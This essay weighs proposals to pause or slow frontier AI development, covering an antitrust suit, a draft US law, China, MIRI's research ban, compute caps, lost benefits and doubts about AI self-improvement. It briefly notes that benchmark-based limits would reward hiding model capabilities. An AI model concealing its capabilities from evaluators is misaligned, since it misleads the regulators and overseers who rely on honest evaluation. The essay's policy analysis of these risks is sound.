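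The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. Their lawyer says that AI could kill everyone if private agreements control its safety. To win, the plaintiffs will probably have to prove an actual agreement, and public praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence of one. Even if the suit fails, it can discourage cooperation, because lawyers may advise companies not to discuss a pause at all. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government to mediate such talks, or at least enable them.

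A law could impose the same limit on everyone. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the US government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the current rate of about one new model every four months, a company could release four more before then. The draft also needs a measure of capability that companies can't manipulate, since a limit on benchmark scores would reward developers for hiding what their models can do.

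Such a law would bind only companies within American reach, but these include most of the leading ones. It would also give American negotiators something to offer China in return for matching limits.

### Rivals who don't stop

Opponents of a pause often say that it would help whichever developer cares least about safety. Anthropic agrees that this is a danger, so its proposal depends on verification. Goldstein points out that the company's analysis never mentions China, and he thinks Beijing is interested in safeguards largely because it wants to reduce the American lead.

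Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. This is a strong reply for a modest slowdown, given how much distillation seems to have helped DeepSeek. It is weaker for a complete stop, since Chinese companies could still catch up with the Americans and then pass them using their own research.

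A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there mostly think an intelligence explosion is impossible or far off, and that Chinese companies care more about applications. If that view is typical, China is less likely to exploit an American pause by racing towards self-improvement, but also less likely to accept intrusive inspections to prevent something it doesn't expect.

### Research without large training runs

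A cap on training runs doesn't cover the experiments that lead to better methods. Under the MIRI draft's compute thresholds, a developer could do a thousand runs of just under 10²² operations each without approval, even though together they would use about ten times the compute of a single banned run. Automated researchers would be good at running many small experiments like these.

MIRI proposes a research ban. Its researchers estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to enforce the ban. But if AI systems can do the research, a few employees with enough chips could replace a large team, and fewer people would know about it. MIRI's researchers acknowledge this problem in the draft and give it as a reason to act before such systems exist.

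Lifland and colleagues' cap on total research compute would fit better, because it counts small experiments as well as large runs. An inspector would still have to distinguish compute used for research from compute used to serve customers, which can look alike from outside. Bodkin and colleagues accept that small open-source projects already run automated research loops without anyone reviewing the steps, but they think the serious danger still requires frontier models and a lot of compute. That is probably right for now, but it becomes less certain each year as methods improve.

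### Lost benefits and protected incumbents

Slower AI would delay cures and economic growth. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose that each year of delay leads to 10 million deaths, and that the whole delay lowers the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. With about 8 billion people alive, the lower risk saves 80 million lives on average, which justifies a delay of up to eight years. To be justified, a 30-year halt would have to lower the risk by almost four points. These numbers are invented and ignore future generations, but they show why a short slowdown is much easier to defend than a halt of decades.

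Limits could also protect the companies that are already ahead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda" meant to slow its rivals, an accusation the company denies. The MIRI draft would have this effect regardless of intent, because existing models would stay in use while nobody could train a new one to compete with them. Governments could respond by regulating prices or requiring companies to license their models, but either would turn a safety treaty into a much larger economic project.

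Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, finds that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated was much weaker than one already before Congress, and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A company that expected strict rules to secure its position would have little reason to propose weak ones. Hashim's explanation, that Anthropic's business interests outweighed its concern for safety, fits the evidence better.

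Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), objects that Anthropic reserves its best model for its own frontier research, which widens its lead. He suggests that anyone who wants a slowdown should instead let everyone except the leading company use the leading model for research. This would spread power more evenly, but it wouldn't stop progress, as he claims it would, because the other companies could use the model to build a better one.

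### Whether the threat is exaggerated

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported doubts that self-improvement is close. The timing of the warning also drew suspicion. Nolan and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) both point out that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell its shares to the public only days earlier. If Chinese readers take the warning for advertising, it will do little to persuade their government to negotiate.

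Motive alone can't settle the matter, and METR, an outside organization, found that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed. But a doubling is still far from a self-reinforcing loop, and technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the 25 interviews. MIRI's researchers reply that even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance that AI better than people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Most respondents put the chance below 10%, but even 5% would be far more than any government accepts from a nuclear power station.

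A sceptic can accept reporting, audits and a short waiting period, because they impose little burden if the danger never appears. They would also provide missing evidence about whether each generation of models does more than the last to build its successor. The case for a decades-long halt depends on the danger being both likely and hard to fix. Supporters of such a halt argue that by the time anyone can prove this, it may be too late to stop.
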